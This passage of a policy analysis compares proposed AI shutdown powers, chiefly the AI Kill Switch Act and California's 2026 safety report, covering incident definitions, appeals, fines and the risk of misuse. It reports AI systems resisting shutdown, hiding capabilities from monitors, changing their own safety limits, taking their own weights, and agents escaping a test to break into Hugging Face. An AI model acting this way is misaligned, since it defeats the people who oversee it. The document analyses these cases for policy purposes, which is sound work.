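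The bill does not require anyone to test the stop mechanism. At the fault rate assumed earlier for the invoice firm's monitor, one fault in 50 years, an untested mechanism has about a 10% chance of being broken after five years. The government would check a company's compliance only after issuing an order, when a broken mechanism would already be causing harm.

#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

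- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for example by changing its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

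Only the second requires any damage, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. But the last two are very broad. Developers have repeatedly found models that hide what they did or exceed their instructions, and an agent that made one unauthorised purchase might meet the definition. If most large developers have an incident like this every year, the definition does little to limit which company the Secretary could act against.

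The list excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill covers systems a company offers to others, which may not include an unreleased model. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, but it might therefore not have applied to the break-in.

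The published text has a drafting date of July 13, more than a week before that disclosure, which helps explain the mismatch. The date also weakens the complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill may be a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

#### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, notify operators and users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance with an audit or inspection and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

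The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would remain in force throughout, so the company could spend a week without its product before it had the department's answer, and its customers would have to rely on their fallbacks. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

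The maximum fine would be $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just reached the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either fine would exceed that income. A company earning $50 billion a year from its models would take in about $137 million a day, and might be willing to pay $20 million a day to delay complying for a few days. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover, so it rises with the size of the company. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the American fine at $20 million a day.

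None of this is law. On November 26 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California's second attempt

California came close to enacting a shutdown requirement with the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a model that cost more than $100 million. A full shutdown meant ending the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies on other people's computers.

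SB 1047 was more careful than the federal bill in two respects. It expressly covered training. The federal bill's list of capabilities doesn't mention training, although OpenAI's September 20 incident happened during it. SB 1047 also required each developer to describe in advance the conditions under which it would shut a model down. But the shutdown clause left the decision to the developer and gave no official the power to order an immediate stop.

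Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, which is in force. Counsel Stack reproduces its reporting rules, which require a developer to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not let the state order a shutdown.

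After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting state officials order an immediate halt when they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect at once while a court reviewed it, and that the developer could ask for a temporary injunction.

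Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. California's emergency services office would then investigate and update the state's safety guidance. The federal bill has no equivalent follow-up and does not require officials to lift an order, so one could remain in force after the danger had passed.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system. Developers of large models would also have to show that they can shut those models down, which would fill the gap the federal bill leaves. The state would cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, about as long as the Hugging Face break-in lasted. Faster reporting may matter as much as the shutdown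 power, because officials can't stop an incident they don't know about.

The recommendations have no force unless the legislature enacts them. The legislature was due to return on December 7, 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation of models but did not endorse the shutdown power in its published reaction.

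### Who decides, and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the American law and national security publication *Lawfare*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would stop a system, what would stop working, and what would justify the decision. The existing and proposed powers differ on all three points.

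| Power | Who can order a stop | What they must establish | How the order ends | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | The Commission lifts it or an EU court annuls it | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | No published standard for AI models | The department relaxes it | In force, used in June 2026 |
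| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | That a covered incident has occurred | The Secretary or a court reverses it | Bill in a House committee |
| California's report | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Officials must lift it when the danger passes, or a court blocks it | Recommendation only |

Lieu argues that because AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, the government needs a federal law that gives it "clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous models. The events of June support the need for a process, since the government showed that it can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people with a letter. A statute that required a specific finding, notice to users and a report to Congress would both confirm and restrain that power. But the restraint would work only if the new law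 replaced the government's existing power under export controls, which the bill leaves unchanged. An official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still use export controls instead.

#### Misuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Reason that the government is far more likely to misuse such a power, or to create new problems with it, than to stop an intrusion. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that states will take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real. He fears this will put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and wants security measures that also distribute power.

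The Kill Switch Act lets one political appointee decide whether to order a stop. The appointee must consult two others, but they cannot veto the decision. The bill also exempts what companies submit from freedom of information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for the public to tell whether an order was justified. The main safeguard is court review, which comes after the stop has taken effect.

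Each order could lapse after about a week unless a court extended it. This would be better than delaying every order until a judge had ruled, which would make the power useless in an emergency. The government could still act at once, but to keep an order in force it would have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration, in private if necessary. California's requirement to lift an order when the danger passes is a step in this direction, though it lets officials decide when that is.

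In California's report, the evidence would come from licensed auditors, who would test models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. The state might assign auditors to developers so that companies could not choose their own. A METR staff member told the California Senate that auditors now face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Independent findings would make regulators less dependent on the company that wants to keep selling the model, and on a single tip like the one that apparently led to the June order.

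#### Essential services

A government order to shut down a model affects everyone who uses it, including hospitals and power companies that did nothing wrong. Suppose that a week-long shutdown costs users $500 million and prevents a possible attack that would cause $10 billion in damage. Disabling only the model's cybersecurity functions costs $25 million, but an attack would still cause a tenth of that damage. Including any attack damage, the narrow measure costs less on average than either a shutdown or doing nothing if the chance of an attack is between about 0.3% and 47.5%.

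This supports preferring limited measures, but it also shows a weakness in California's wording. If officials must choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, they might feel obliged to order a full shutdown even at a 5% risk, because disabling one function would not remove all of the danger. To choose a more limited measure, they would need permission to accept a small remaining risk.

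The federal bill protects essential services less than it seems to. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an individual order only has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm that the stop itself would do. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that harm each time they shut a model down, and a similar duty could be added to the federal bill in one sentence.

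#### Whether an order would work

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill quickly enough against cyberattacks. He is probably right about the timing, because the July agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face in under half an hour, less time than a cabinet secretary would need to consult two colleagues. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a harder case, in which a model has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An order to the developer would then work only if the developer had a stop mechanism that the model couldn't reach.

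A government order is more useful when an incident lasts for days and the company won't act or can't agree internally on what to do. In a fast emergency, the duty to maintain a stop mechanism is more useful, because the company's staff can use the mechanism without waiting for the government. Legislators could enact that duty, with regular tests, even if they never agreed on who should be able to give orders.

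Some critics oppose the duty too. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a mandatory switch would create a new weakness throughout the country's digital infrastructure. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s designed to give the US government the keys to users' messages. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Kill Switch Act would leave control with the developer, which can already cut off its customers. But attackers would value a control that could shut down a model used by thousands of companies, so developers would need to protect it at least as well as the model's weights.

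The article favors mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These measures could prevent some emergencies but would not end one already under way. Thierer also warns that companies might do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety, a concern similar to the one Newsom gave for his 2024 veto. Regular tests would at least ensure that companies met the legal minimum.

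#### The administration and the new Congress

President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. In September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with him that relies mostly on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition and the stock market. So his administration generally opposes new restrictions, but it issued the only known federal order that took a frontier model out of use. As long as the government keeps the power to stop models without rules, opponents of regulation can't easily argue that it should have no role in stopping them.

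Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). To override a presidential veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, since an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in both parties in ideas such as mandatory kill switches, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

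Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster, but Congress could still limit what states do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as independent audits and incident reporting. That would remove much of the evidence California wants to base its orders on. One of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but no text had followed by November 26.
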